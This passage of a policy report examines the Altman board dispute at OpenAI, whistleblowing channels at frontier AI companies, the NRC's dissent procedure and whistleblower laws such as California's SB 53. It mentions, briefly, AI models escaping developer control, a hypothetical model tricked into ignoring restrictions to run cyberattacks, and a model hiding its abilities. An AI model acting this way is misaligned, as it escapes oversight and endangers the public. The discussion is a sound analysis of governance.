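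The second finding, on which OpenAI's defenders have relied heavily, is about the directors' reasons for removing Altman. It doesn't mean that the lawyers inspected OpenAI's safety work and found it adequate. It is also compatible with Toner's allegation, because a director might have no particular fear about any product and still refuse to keep a chief executive who gives her wrong information about safety reviews. The listed concerns include OpenAI's statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not Altman's statements to the board, which were the subject of the board's complaint. Taylor told reporters that the matter was "simply a breakdown in trust", which doesn't explain whether Altman had given the directors good reason to distrust him.

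### What the trial and The New Yorker added

Musk's 2024 suit went to trial in spring 2026. The trial was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission rather than the board dispute, but several of the main witnesses to the dispute testified under oath. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's removal. She described a pattern of behaviour related to his "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight. Altman rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, and OpenAI called Musk's suit sour grapes from a competitor.

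On 18 May 2026 the jury found, after two hours, that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for filing his claims. It did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict is not evidence either way on whether Altman misled his board. The jury was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding on the deadline (Fortune, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

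Sutskever's testimony is more useful than the verdict. Lying under oath is a crime, so he was less likely to lie deliberately, though he could still have been mistaken. He runs a rival AI company, but he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees. He confirmed that he had believed Altman was a persistent liar, which was unhelpful to a company in which he held a stake. He also admitted that he had failed to check his sources, which damaged his own credibility. Both statements are easier to believe because each went against one of his interests.

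In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and interviews with more than 100 people. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the documents included memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. Amodei wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pushes “people-first” AI policy as scrutiny of leadership grows* (2026). Altman disputed or played down several of the claims. He said some inconsistencies reflected how quickly the field changes, and admitted he used to avoid conflict.

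Amodei's notes from his time at OpenAI predate what Murati told Sutskever in 2023, so they are partly independent evidence. But he too had wanted power there. According to Sutskever's memo, Amodei had asked to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. If this is accurate, it shows how avoiding conflict could look like deceit, because if two people who disagree both think the chief executive agrees with them, one of them will later feel lied to.

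Farrow and Marantz described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". How much such an accumulation proves depends on how its author collected the examples. Suppose an honest but hurried chief executive makes 2,000 factual statements to colleagues in two years and gets 1 percent of them wrong. He would have made 20 false statements, enough to fill a long memo. If the errors were accidental, about half should have gone against his interests. The probability that ten such errors would all favour him is only $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000, but this calculation is valid only if the collector also recorded the errors that hurt him. Sutskever was gathering support for a dismissal he already wanted. A complete set of statements, such as everything Altman told the board about safety reviews in 2023, would be far better evidence than a longer list of examples.

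The table sorts the main allegations into three groups. An allegation is confirmed if both sides accept it or good evidence establishes it, disputed if people with first-hand knowledge contradict each other, and unresolved if the evidence needed to decide it is missing.

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The directors removed Altman because they no longer trusted him to be candid | Confirmed | The board's statement, WilmerHale's findings, Toner's testimony |
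| The board acted without a full inquiry | Confirmed | WilmerHale's findings, and Sutskever called the process rushed |
| Sutskever's memo relied largely on Murati | Confirmed | Sutskever's testimony |
| Altman habitually deceived his executives | Disputed | Murati and Sutskever say so, and Altman rejects the description |
| Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes | Disputed | Toner says so, and Altman disagrees with her recollection |
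| Altman misreported the lawyers' view on reviewing a new model | Unresolved | Murati's testimony, without a full record of what Kwon told Altman |
| GPT-4 Turbo skipped a safety review that it needed | Unresolved | Sutskever doesn't know, and the panel's records would show it |

### Candour toward overseers

Whether or not the board was right about Altman, its complaint concerned candour, which matters to safety at any AI company. Directors don't run tests or read logs, so they depend on the executives they supervise to tell them what the tests found and whether any were skipped. Being candid with directors means telling them what they need to know to supervise, including bad news they haven't asked for. An executive can fail to do this without saying anything false, for example by describing nine completed reviews and not mentioning a tenth that wasn't completed.

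Misleading a board about safety is a safety failure even if no model is dangerous, because it hides risk from people who could act on it. Suppose that 5 percent of a company's new models are dangerous, that a safety review catches four out of five of these, and that the board approves only models that have passed. About 1 percent of the models it approves will then be dangerous. If an executive falsely tells the board that an unreviewed model has passed, the chance that the model is dangerous is 5 percent. Nineteen times out of twenty the model will be safe, and the executive can truthfully say so afterwards, but the board will still have accepted about five times the risk it meant to.

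The failure also doesn't depend on intent. If Altman told the board that the panel had approved three additions when it had approved one, the directors had the wrong information whether he lied, misremembered or repeated somebody else's mistake. An outsider can therefore conclude from the minutes and the panel's records that there was a safety failure, without deciding whether anyone was dishonest. Calling it a lie requires evidence of what he knew at the time.

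Murati's allegation is slightly different because she reported to Altman rather than overseeing him. But when OpenAI announced his removal, it said she already led the company's safety functions. If he gave her false information about a safety review, he misled the executive responsible for making sure such reviews happened.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes that AI companies set up a team to check how well they manage their risks. The team would report directly to the board rather than to senior management, making the board less dependent on the chief executive's word. Many listed companies, particularly in finance, already have one. Schuett argues that such a team could give directors a more accurate picture of the current risk and also receive reports from whistleblowers. He acknowledges that it would slow work down, that senior management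 could capture it, and that its value depends on whether its members can recognise bad practice. A competent audit team could have checked the safety panel's own records and told OpenAI's directors whether GPT-4 Turbo had been through the panel, so that they didn't have to rely on screenshots chosen by one of Altman's deputies.

### Whether the board dressed up a loss of trust as governance

Critics of the old board think the directors had simply fallen out with Altman and used the language of governance to justify removing him. Quite a lot of evidence supports this view. Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Toner also had a personal stake. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever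 and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and at one point Sutskever supported the idea.

The critics can also cite Sutskever's testimony that, on the weekend after the removal, the board discussed a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. He opposed it but remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. This is weak evidence that the directors had planned a merger beforehand, because Sutskever didn't know which side had made the first approach, and a board whose staff were about to walk out had good reason to look for a rescuer. The directors may have sincerely thought that Anthropic would be safer, but the merger would still have put a competitor in charge of OpenAI.

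Toner also told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission, according to Sutskever. The directors' duty was to a nonprofit mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and closing a sufficiently dangerous company could serve that mission, though the idea must have sounded senseless to many employees. Sutskever accepted it for extreme hypothetical cases but thought that OpenAI in November 2023 was nowhere near one. They disagreed about how bad things were at the company, and the board never gave the staff any facts to judge that by.

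Still, the critics' explanation doesn't fit some of the evidence. The board complained about its chief executive's candour and didn't claim a safety emergency. WilmerHale found that it had stated its real reasons. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, and two of the three lost their seats. More importantly, the critics treat a loss of trust and a governance problem as alternatives. A board can't supervise a chief executive if it can't believe his reports, so if its distrust is justified, it has a governance problem regardless of how the relationship broke down.

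The critics have a stronger case about the process. The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour in a statement that called their own review "deliberative", but WilmerHale's account was that they acted without a full inquiry, and Sutskever's was that they rushed. Their description was generous to themselves, and outsiders should hold them to the standard they applied to Altman. The directors could also easily have strengthened their case. Sutskever had suggested in the memo that they speak to certain people, but he didn't know whether they ever did. They could have called Kwon to check the claim about the safety panel and Lightcap to check the one about Y Combinator.

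## Reporting channels inside the companies

Ilya Sutskever could send his memo about Sam Altman straight to OpenAI's directors because he was one of them. An engineer who discovers that her team skipped a safety test usually doesn't know any directors, so she needs somebody to report to and some idea of what that person will do with the report. OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line in April 2024, according to OpenAI (2026), and Anthropic has one for breaches of its safety policy. Outsiders can't watch these channels at work, but both companies have published rules for them. The rules show roughly what would happen at each company if the engineer reported that staff had begun using a new model before anyone had run a test that the company's safety framework requires.

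### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January 2026 separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally violating the company's policies on safe development. Safety concerns include weak safeguards, gaps in testing and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework. An engineer can report either kind to the Compliance team or the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages.

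If OpenAI treats her report as misconduct, it follows these steps:

1. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the report to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. It may also notify the board's Audit Committee if the allegation is serious.
3. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.
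4. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then agrees the outcome and any discipline with "the appropriate manager".
5. The company gives the engineer an update within 30 days of her report, barring extenuating circumstances, and tells her when it has resolved the matter.
6. In some cases, including those about retaliation or harassment, it may contact her again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask whether anyone has punished her.

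If OpenAI treats the report as a safety concern, Compliance reviews it with experts on the subject. They assess whether the right people made the decision, or are making it, with enough information. They may conclude that the right people were involved and end the review, or they may take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI writes that this process "is not considered a formal investigation". It promises to tell the engineer when the review is over but sets no deadline for finishing it.

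OpenAI's reason is that judging safety questions takes a lot of context, so staff usually do better to raise them in ordinary research and launch discussions. It adds that people can disagree about safety in good faith, and that a review won't satisfy everyone who asks for one. This is sensible for real disagreements about risk, because a compliance officer has no special ability to decide how much risk a company should accept. But she can find out whether the people who made the decision had seen the evidence.

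The engineer's complaint is different because whether anyone ran the test doesn't depend on who made the decision. If executives knew the test was missing and accepted the risk, reviewers could correctly conclude that the right people had decided with enough information, and close the review without anyone saying whether OpenAI had broken its own framework. The review is therefore much better at catching problems executives don't know about than problems they have already accepted.

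It's unclear which procedure would apply to her report. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but an intentional violation of a safety policy as misconduct. She probably can't know whether anyone skipped the test on purpose, and finding out would normally take an investigation. The missing test might also violate California law, which requires large AI companies to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI counts violations of law as misconduct whether or not they were intentional. The policy doesn't explain who chooses the procedure or how an employee can contest the choice. An employee who wants an investigation therefore has a reason to allege intent or illegality, even though both are harder to prove than a missing test.

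### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its safety policy

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. An engineer can first raise a concern informally, which suits someone who isn't sure what the rules require, or file a formal report. The reporting policy also provides for an anonymous hotline and quarterly updates to the board.

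The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, described the first published version of these rules in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the safety policy (Jared Kaplan at the time). Reports about the officer's own conduct go to Anthropic's president instead. NAVEX, which publishes the benchmark figures on workplace reports, supplies the hotline.

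The recipients know the safety policy well and have the authority to act quickly, but they aren't independent of management. Under version 2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer approved decisions to train and deploy models, interpreted the policy in unclear cases, and handled reports of noncompliance. The officer might therefore have approved the model the engineer is complaining about. The engineer could then go to the president, Daniela Amodei, but Amodei is a co-founder of the company and the sister of its chief executive. The quarterly updates are a useful check because directors can ask about a report that an executive has rejected, if the update mentions it.

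Anthropic's narrow reporting policy covers an alleged breach like the engineer's but not many other complaints. Anthropic told AIWI that it handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two more channels for safety: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, and a general forum where staff can suggest improvements. An employee who thinks Anthropic is following its rules but the rules are too weak would presumably have to use the forum.

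The scope also changes whenever Anthropic revises its safety policy. Anthropic wrote the February reporting rules to match version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. After the company dropped its pledge to pause, an employee who thought it should pause could no longer report a breach of that pledge.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Misconduct of any kind, and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
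| Recipient | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance or the Integrity Line for misconduct; Compliance or the Integrity Line for escalated safety concerns | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about the officer |
| Deadlines | Two business days and 30 days for misconduct, none for a safety review | Quarterly updates, which go to the board |
| Appeal | None described | A separate route for reports about the officer |
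| Publication of results | None promised | A promise of internal and external reviews, but none to publish what they find |

At either company, the contents of an anonymous report can still help identify the engineer. OpenAI says it can't use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify her, but if only four people could have known that the test was missing, her manager has a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly.

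### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's criticisms

AIWI began a campaign in July 2025 to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and more than 35 people and organisations signed its call. It wants companies to publish the full policy at a minimum, and ideally evidence of how well the system works. AIWI argues in *AI Companies* that a company loses nothing by publishing, since a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 percent of which published statistics about their cases.

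The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. OpenAI also cites national security as a reason to keep trade secrets confidential, except in disclosures that the law protects. Those are fair reasons to stop an employee from giving a model's design to a newspaper, but they don't justify hiding how many people used a hotline. One company, which The Information doesn't name, answered AIWI's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

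AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new OpenAI policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. It runs to 13 pages, while the 2024 version had three. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the older text and judged that the new one at least partly met eight of them. OpenAI said that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. AIWI's remaining criticisms are more serious than the count suggests:

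- OpenAI doesn't explain how far Compliance is independent of its lawyers, HR and executives.
- An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no stated appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee.
- Only the appendix for the EU requires the employee's consent before the company shares her identity.
- American employees may be unable to enforce the promises in court, except where a statute already protects them.
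- OpenAI doesn't mention monitoring how the system performs or reporting the results to staff, the board or the public.

AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them down. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that the people who handle reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without asking permission. If true, that would answer much of the first criticism. But all four companies chose the strongest option on the form, and nobody outside the companies has confirmed their answers.

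AIWI was kinder to Anthropic. It praised the first version of Anthropic's rules because no other frontier company had published its own without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That seems too generous, because the Californian law that requires an anonymous channel took effect about two weeks after Anthropic published them. AIWI also couldn't tell how far the rules covered research partners and contractors, or which law supported Anthropic's statement that raising a concern internally is a protected activity.

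AIWI's warning to employees applies to every company. It cites research by the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who first reported internally account for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This sounds alarming, but most people report internally first, so they would make up most of the cases even if the risk were the same for everyone. Among those who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021, about 75 percent had tried an internal route first. If the same share held for all whistleblowers, the rate of retaliation against those who started inside would be

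$$\frac{90/75}{10/25}=3$$

times the rate for those who went straight outside. If 90 percent of all whistleblowers start inside, there is no difference at all. Part of any difference would also arise because a company can't punish an informant it doesn't know about. The figures are therefore a reason for the engineer to see a lawyer early, as AIWI recommends, but they don't establish that internal channels are traps.

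Some employees suspect that their company's reporting channels are dangerous to use. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many didn't know about or understand their company's system. One respondent to its anonymous survey expected that using an official channel would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when somebody took a training course on reporting. AIWI doesn't give the number of people it interviewed, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk to it. But employees who believe a channel is dangerous will avoid it whether or not they are right, so a company has good reason to find out how common the belief is.

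### What Google, Meta and xAI disclose

In the newest comparison of the companies, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy. The reviewers credited the better policies for offering several ways to report, some of them anonymous, and for covering breaches of safety frameworks. They found much less information about how companies investigate reports or check that their reporting systems work, and even the best scored at or near zero on parts of this. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) gave all eight companies zero for both appeals and measuring effectiveness.

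Anthropic received a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. These grades cover company structure and the treatment of past critics as well as reporting channels.

Google publishes a code of conduct with reporting channels and a promise of no retaliation, but keeps its detailed policies internal. In the 2025 survey, Google DeepMind said that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. It also said employees may go to the board or leadership, and to outside authorities, if it misses a deadline. As described, that is stronger than OpenAI's promise, but outsiders can't read the policy to check for exceptions. Max Tegmark, who founded the institute, told Fortune (2025) that Google's openness about its policy was an example of progress. But AIWI notes that Google ranked among the bottom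 three in an evaluation of the whistleblowing systems of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands.

Meta's code of conduct mentions a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that the Future of Life Institute couldn't find published. Meta answered the institute's survey in 2026 after refusing the year before, and the reviewers thought its policy reasonable. They marked the company down for how it treats critics, especially for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In March 2025, an arbitrator ordered its best-known critic, former Facebook policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams, to stop promoting her memoir. Meta called the book false and defamatory and said it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour. Even if Meta is right about the book, an employee deciding whether to report a problem will notice what happened to her.

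xAI said in 2025 that it had an unpublished policy, which covered only violations of law and set no deadlines. It didn't answer the 2026 survey. Under such a policy, an engineer who thought that a lawful release was dangerous would have no assurance that the channel was meant for her.

The reviewers also marked OpenAI down for its disputed dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, the executive who had opposed its plan for erotica. The grade doesn't establish that the dismissal was retaliation. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, and others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance when outsiders can't find a reporting channel at a company.

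### A channel built for disagreement

An employee who thinks a decision was wrong wants an answer to her objection, and OpenAI's review of who made the decision may not provide one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, has had a formal procedure for such objections since 1980. Its employees can file a Differing Professional Opinion against an established agency position on a technical, legal or policy question. The NRC handles personal grievances and allegations of wrongdoing separately, so reviewers can concentrate on whether the opinion is right.

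The agency's Management Directive 10.159 sets out the process:

1. After trying to resolve the matter informally, the employee writes a statement of the agency's position, her objection, and what could happen if the agency doesn't change course.
2. A programme manager checks that the objection qualifies. The head of the relevant office or region then appoints a panel, normally of three people, and the employee can propose candidates for one of the places.
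3. The panel confirms with the employee what the issues are, examines the evidence and writes a report with recommendations.
4. The head of the office or region decides the case and gives the employee written reasons.
5. The employee can appeal to the agency's top staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners themselves.
6. The agency publishes a short summary of the outcome. If the employee wants the case file made public, the agency reviews it for sensitive information and can release it.

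The written statement is useful because the employee has to say exactly what she disputes, and the panel then has to answer that point. Her right to propose a member makes it harder for managers to fill the panel with people who already agree with them. But a manager still makes the decision, and that manager often heads the office whose position the employee is challenging.

Employees file only a handful of these opinions a year, so individual cases are a better guide to the process than success rates. In the early 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, warned that cracked tubes in a reactor's steam generators could fail one after another during an accident. The dispute lasted most of a decade. In 2001 a group drawn from the agency's independent safety advisers gave him a serious technical answer, finding merit in some of his points, rejecting others and recommending more research.

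In 2013, Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed an opinion arguing that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it met the earthquake standard in its operating licence. New studies suggested that nearby faults could shake the plant at up to about 0.7 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Peck argued that the licence required comparing this shaking with a design earthquake of 0.4 g. The NRC answered that the plant had already passed an evaluation for shaking of 0.75 g from another fault. It rejected his opinion in May 2014 and his appeal that September, and the plant kept running throughout.

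Much of that dispute was about which standard the licence applied, so Peck could have been right about the rule even if the plant was safe. The press obtained his opinion in August 2014, before the NRC released the file. The release let outsiders read both his argument and the agency's reasons for rejecting it. They can rarely do this when an employee loses an argument at an AI company.

Critics object that the process is slow and that managers judge their own decisions. Some employees say using it damaged their careers. In a 2018 study by NRC staff on reprisal and its chilling effect, people who had filed opinions described lower performance ratings and exclusion from work. Their accounts don't prove that filing caused the treatment, but colleagues who hear them may decide not to file.

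An AI company would need a faster version, since it may release several models in the time that Peck waited. A panel could have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. If an OpenAI employee had argued before the release that the framework required misalignment safeguards, the panel would have had to explain in writing why the framework did or didn't require them. That dated explanation would have been good evidence of what the company thought its rule meant, and OpenAI could have published it afterwards without revealing anything about the model's design.

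### Why more reports can be a good sign

A company might worry that publishing a large number of reports would make it look dangerous. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied a closely related question in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), which AIWI cites in its campaign. They obtained nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US firms that used NAVEX's systems. They then examined how heavily employees used the system and how that related to later lawsuits and government fines, allowing for differences between firms such as size.

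Firms with more reports had fewer material lawsuits and fines, and paid less when they had them. In a 2018 article on an earlier version of the work, Welch and Stubben wrote that using the reporting system one standard deviation more was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent less paid in settlements over three years. A difference of one standard deviation is fairly large but common.

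This is probably because the number of reports depends on both how many problems employees notice and how willing they are to report them. If employees at one company notice 100 problems and report 10 percent of them, while employees at another notice 40 and report half, the first company gets 10 reports and the second gets 20, even though the first has more than twice as many problems. Managers at the first company also remain unaware of the other 90 problems, some of which may end in court.

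Stubben and Welch couldn't assign firms to receive more reports, so they didn't prove that reporting prevents lawsuits. Well-run firms may have both more trusting employees and fewer legal problems. NAVEX also sells the reporting systems, though it doesn't control what happens in court. A bigger problem in applying the study to AI companies is that workplace reports are mostly about matters such as harassment and theft. A hotline can work very well for those problems and still miss a model that hides its abilities. Fines and lawsuits are also a poor measure of dangers that no law yet covers. The study is good evidence against treating a high number of reports as a bad sign, but it doesn't show that more reporting makes frontier models safer.

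### Figures a company could publish

AIWI suggests several figures for judging a channel, including outcomes, retaliation complaints and the share of anonymous reports. The table combines AIWI's suggestions with others that follow from the two published policies.

| Figure, published each year | What it would help an outsider judge |
|---|---|
| Reports per 100 staff, by type | Whether people use the channel, and for what |
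| Share closed as too vague, or moved from an investigation to a review | Whether the company sorts reports in a way that avoids investigations |
| Share substantiated, by type, and what the company changed | Whether reports lead to anything |
| Typical and longest time to an outcome, and how many came after the model's release | Whether answers arrive in time to matter |
| Number that reached the board or its safety committee | Whether directors hear bad news |
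| Appeals, and how many succeeded | Whether anyone can correct a wrong decision |
| Retaliation complaints and their outcomes | Whether reporting is safe |
| Share of reporters who left within a year, compared with similar staff | Whether there is retaliation that nobody complains about |
| Share of reports made anonymously, over several years | Whether trust is growing |
| From an anonymous staff survey, the share who know the channel, who saw a problem, and who reported it | How many problems never reach the channel |

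The survey makes the number of reports much easier to interpret. If a company receives 20 reports and its survey suggests that employees report half of the problems they notice, they probably noticed about 40. Without the survey, an outsider can't tell whether a company has few reports because it has few problems or because employees are afraid to report them.

The number of people who leave after making reports will usually be small, so outsiders should interpret it carefully. Suppose 15 percent of comparable employees leave in a year, and 4 of the 10 people who made reports do. By chance alone, four or more of the ten would leave about 5 percent of the time. That is a good reason to ask what happened to those four, but it doesn't prove retaliation, especially if an outsider looks at several companies and notices only the worst.

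Publishing small numbers can also reveal who made a report. If a company discloses that one employee reported a breach of its safety framework in March, her colleagues may know who she is. The company could combine figures from several years or publish ranges, and let an outside reviewer see the exact figures. It should also avoid rewarding managers for a low number of reports, since the easiest way to keep the number low is to persuade employees not to report.

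## Legal protection and reporting to outside authorities

If a company closes an engineer's report without an answer she accepts, she can take it to a regulator, a prosecutor or a member of Congress. Whether the company may then punish her depends largely on whether she reported something illegal. Congress has never passed a general whistleblower law for private companies, only dozens of laws on particular subjects, such as securities fraud. Most of these protect only people who report a suspected violation, and many of the dangers that AI staff describe don't violate any law.

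Some laws go further and protect people who report dangers. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) cites a federal statute that protects railroad workers who report "a hazardous safety or security condition". Federal employees may report substantial and specific dangers whether or not anyone broke a law. Staff at AI companies had no similar federal protection in 2025 and still have none.

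Bullock and Arnold illustrated the gap with an invented case that June. A routine test shows that a company's new model, when tricked into ignoring its restrictions, can plan and carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and it publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee then confidentially reports this to a government agency. Bullock and Arnold doubted that she would have any legal recourse if the company fired her.

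The table compares the laws that an AI company's employee might now rely on, together with the main federal proposal, S. 1792.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Belief required | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of federal, state or local law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues able to investigate | Reasonable cause to believe | Damages, court orders, fines of up to $10,000 |
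| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for certain serious risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, certain colleagues | Reasonable cause to believe | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, directors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act, or acts that defeat its purpose | The company, national authorities, EU bodies, sometimes the public | Reasonable grounds to believe | Set by each country, with the burden of proof on the employer |
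| S. 1792 (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators, the US attorney general, Congress | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger | Managers and public bodies | Reasonable belief | Reinstatement, back pay, penalties |
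| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific danger | Managers and public bodies | Good-faith belief | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |

### California

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers employees in every industry, and the attorney general runs a hotline for their reports. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the section leaves out contractors, whom frontier AI companies often use to test their models, and doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

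The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) partly fills the second gap. It requires large AI companies to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Because breaking these rules is illegal, any employee in California can report a breach under section 1102.5. An employee who knows that a company's published account of its safety work is false can now tell the attorney general and be legally protected.

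The act also protects reports of danger when nobody has broken a law, but only if they come from a "covered employee". This means someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as deaths after a company loses control of a model. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that this could include everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team, and that a court may have to decide. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that earlier drafts were broader and included contractors.

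The danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. The legislature defined that as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model also has to contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
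- by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

A risk of 49 deaths therefore doesn't count, and neither does a cyberattack that a human criminal directs, whatever its size. The employee in Bullock and Arnold's example would still struggle to get protection for reporting the danger, because tens of millions of dollars is far below the threshold. Reporting the company's public statements would give her a better chance of protection, particularly if they misdescribed how the company had followed its framework.

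Under the act, companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. They must give the employee who reported a monthly update on the investigation and their response, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. For covered employees, this goes beyond OpenAI's own policy, which sets no deadline for a safety review. An employee may use the channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger, but the act protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If her belief is sincere but poorly supported, and her manager works out who she is and retaliates, she may have no claim under the act even though she used the channel properly.

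An employee who sues has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. This rule matters because companies nearly always give another reason for the punishment. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, use OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister as an example and argue that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation. The rule would make such cases easier to prove, but it probably wouldn't have helped Beiermeister under SB 53, since her reported objections concerned erotica and child safety rather than a catastrophic risk.

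From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must report each year to the legislature and the governor on the employee reports it has reviewed. The state's Office of Emergency Services must do the same for serious incidents. Both will publish only anonymised totals, and the underlying reports are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders are unlikely to learn which company a warning concerned. As with a company's own hotline, a total of zero wouldn't show that there were no problems. It might only mean that no employee was sure the law covered them.

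### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. On the same day, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models and to fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People who have worked with a model's developer can use it to send encrypted reports in any official EU language and answer the office's questions, all without giving their names. During the tool's first eight months, people whose reports concerned only the AI Act couldn't count on the directive's protection.

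The directive covers far more people than the Californian laws. Besides those in the table, it protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the whistleblower's report. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this would be valuable around San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI. Once a worker shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had other grounds for what it did. She doesn't have to report to the company first, and a report to the AI Office counts the same as one to a national authority.

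The directive mainly concerns breaches, but it leaves a smaller gap than most American law for two reasons. First, a breach includes an act that defeats "the object or the purpose" of a rule, even if it respects the wording. Second, the AI Act's duties are broad. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods and assess and reduce "systemic risks", so a company that ignores a serious danger will often be in breach. Companies that signed the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also promised not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about such risks, but Meta declined to sign.

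The EU directive works through each member state's law and courts, so it is most useful to people who work in the EU, and most staff at the American companies work elsewhere.

### The proposed federal law

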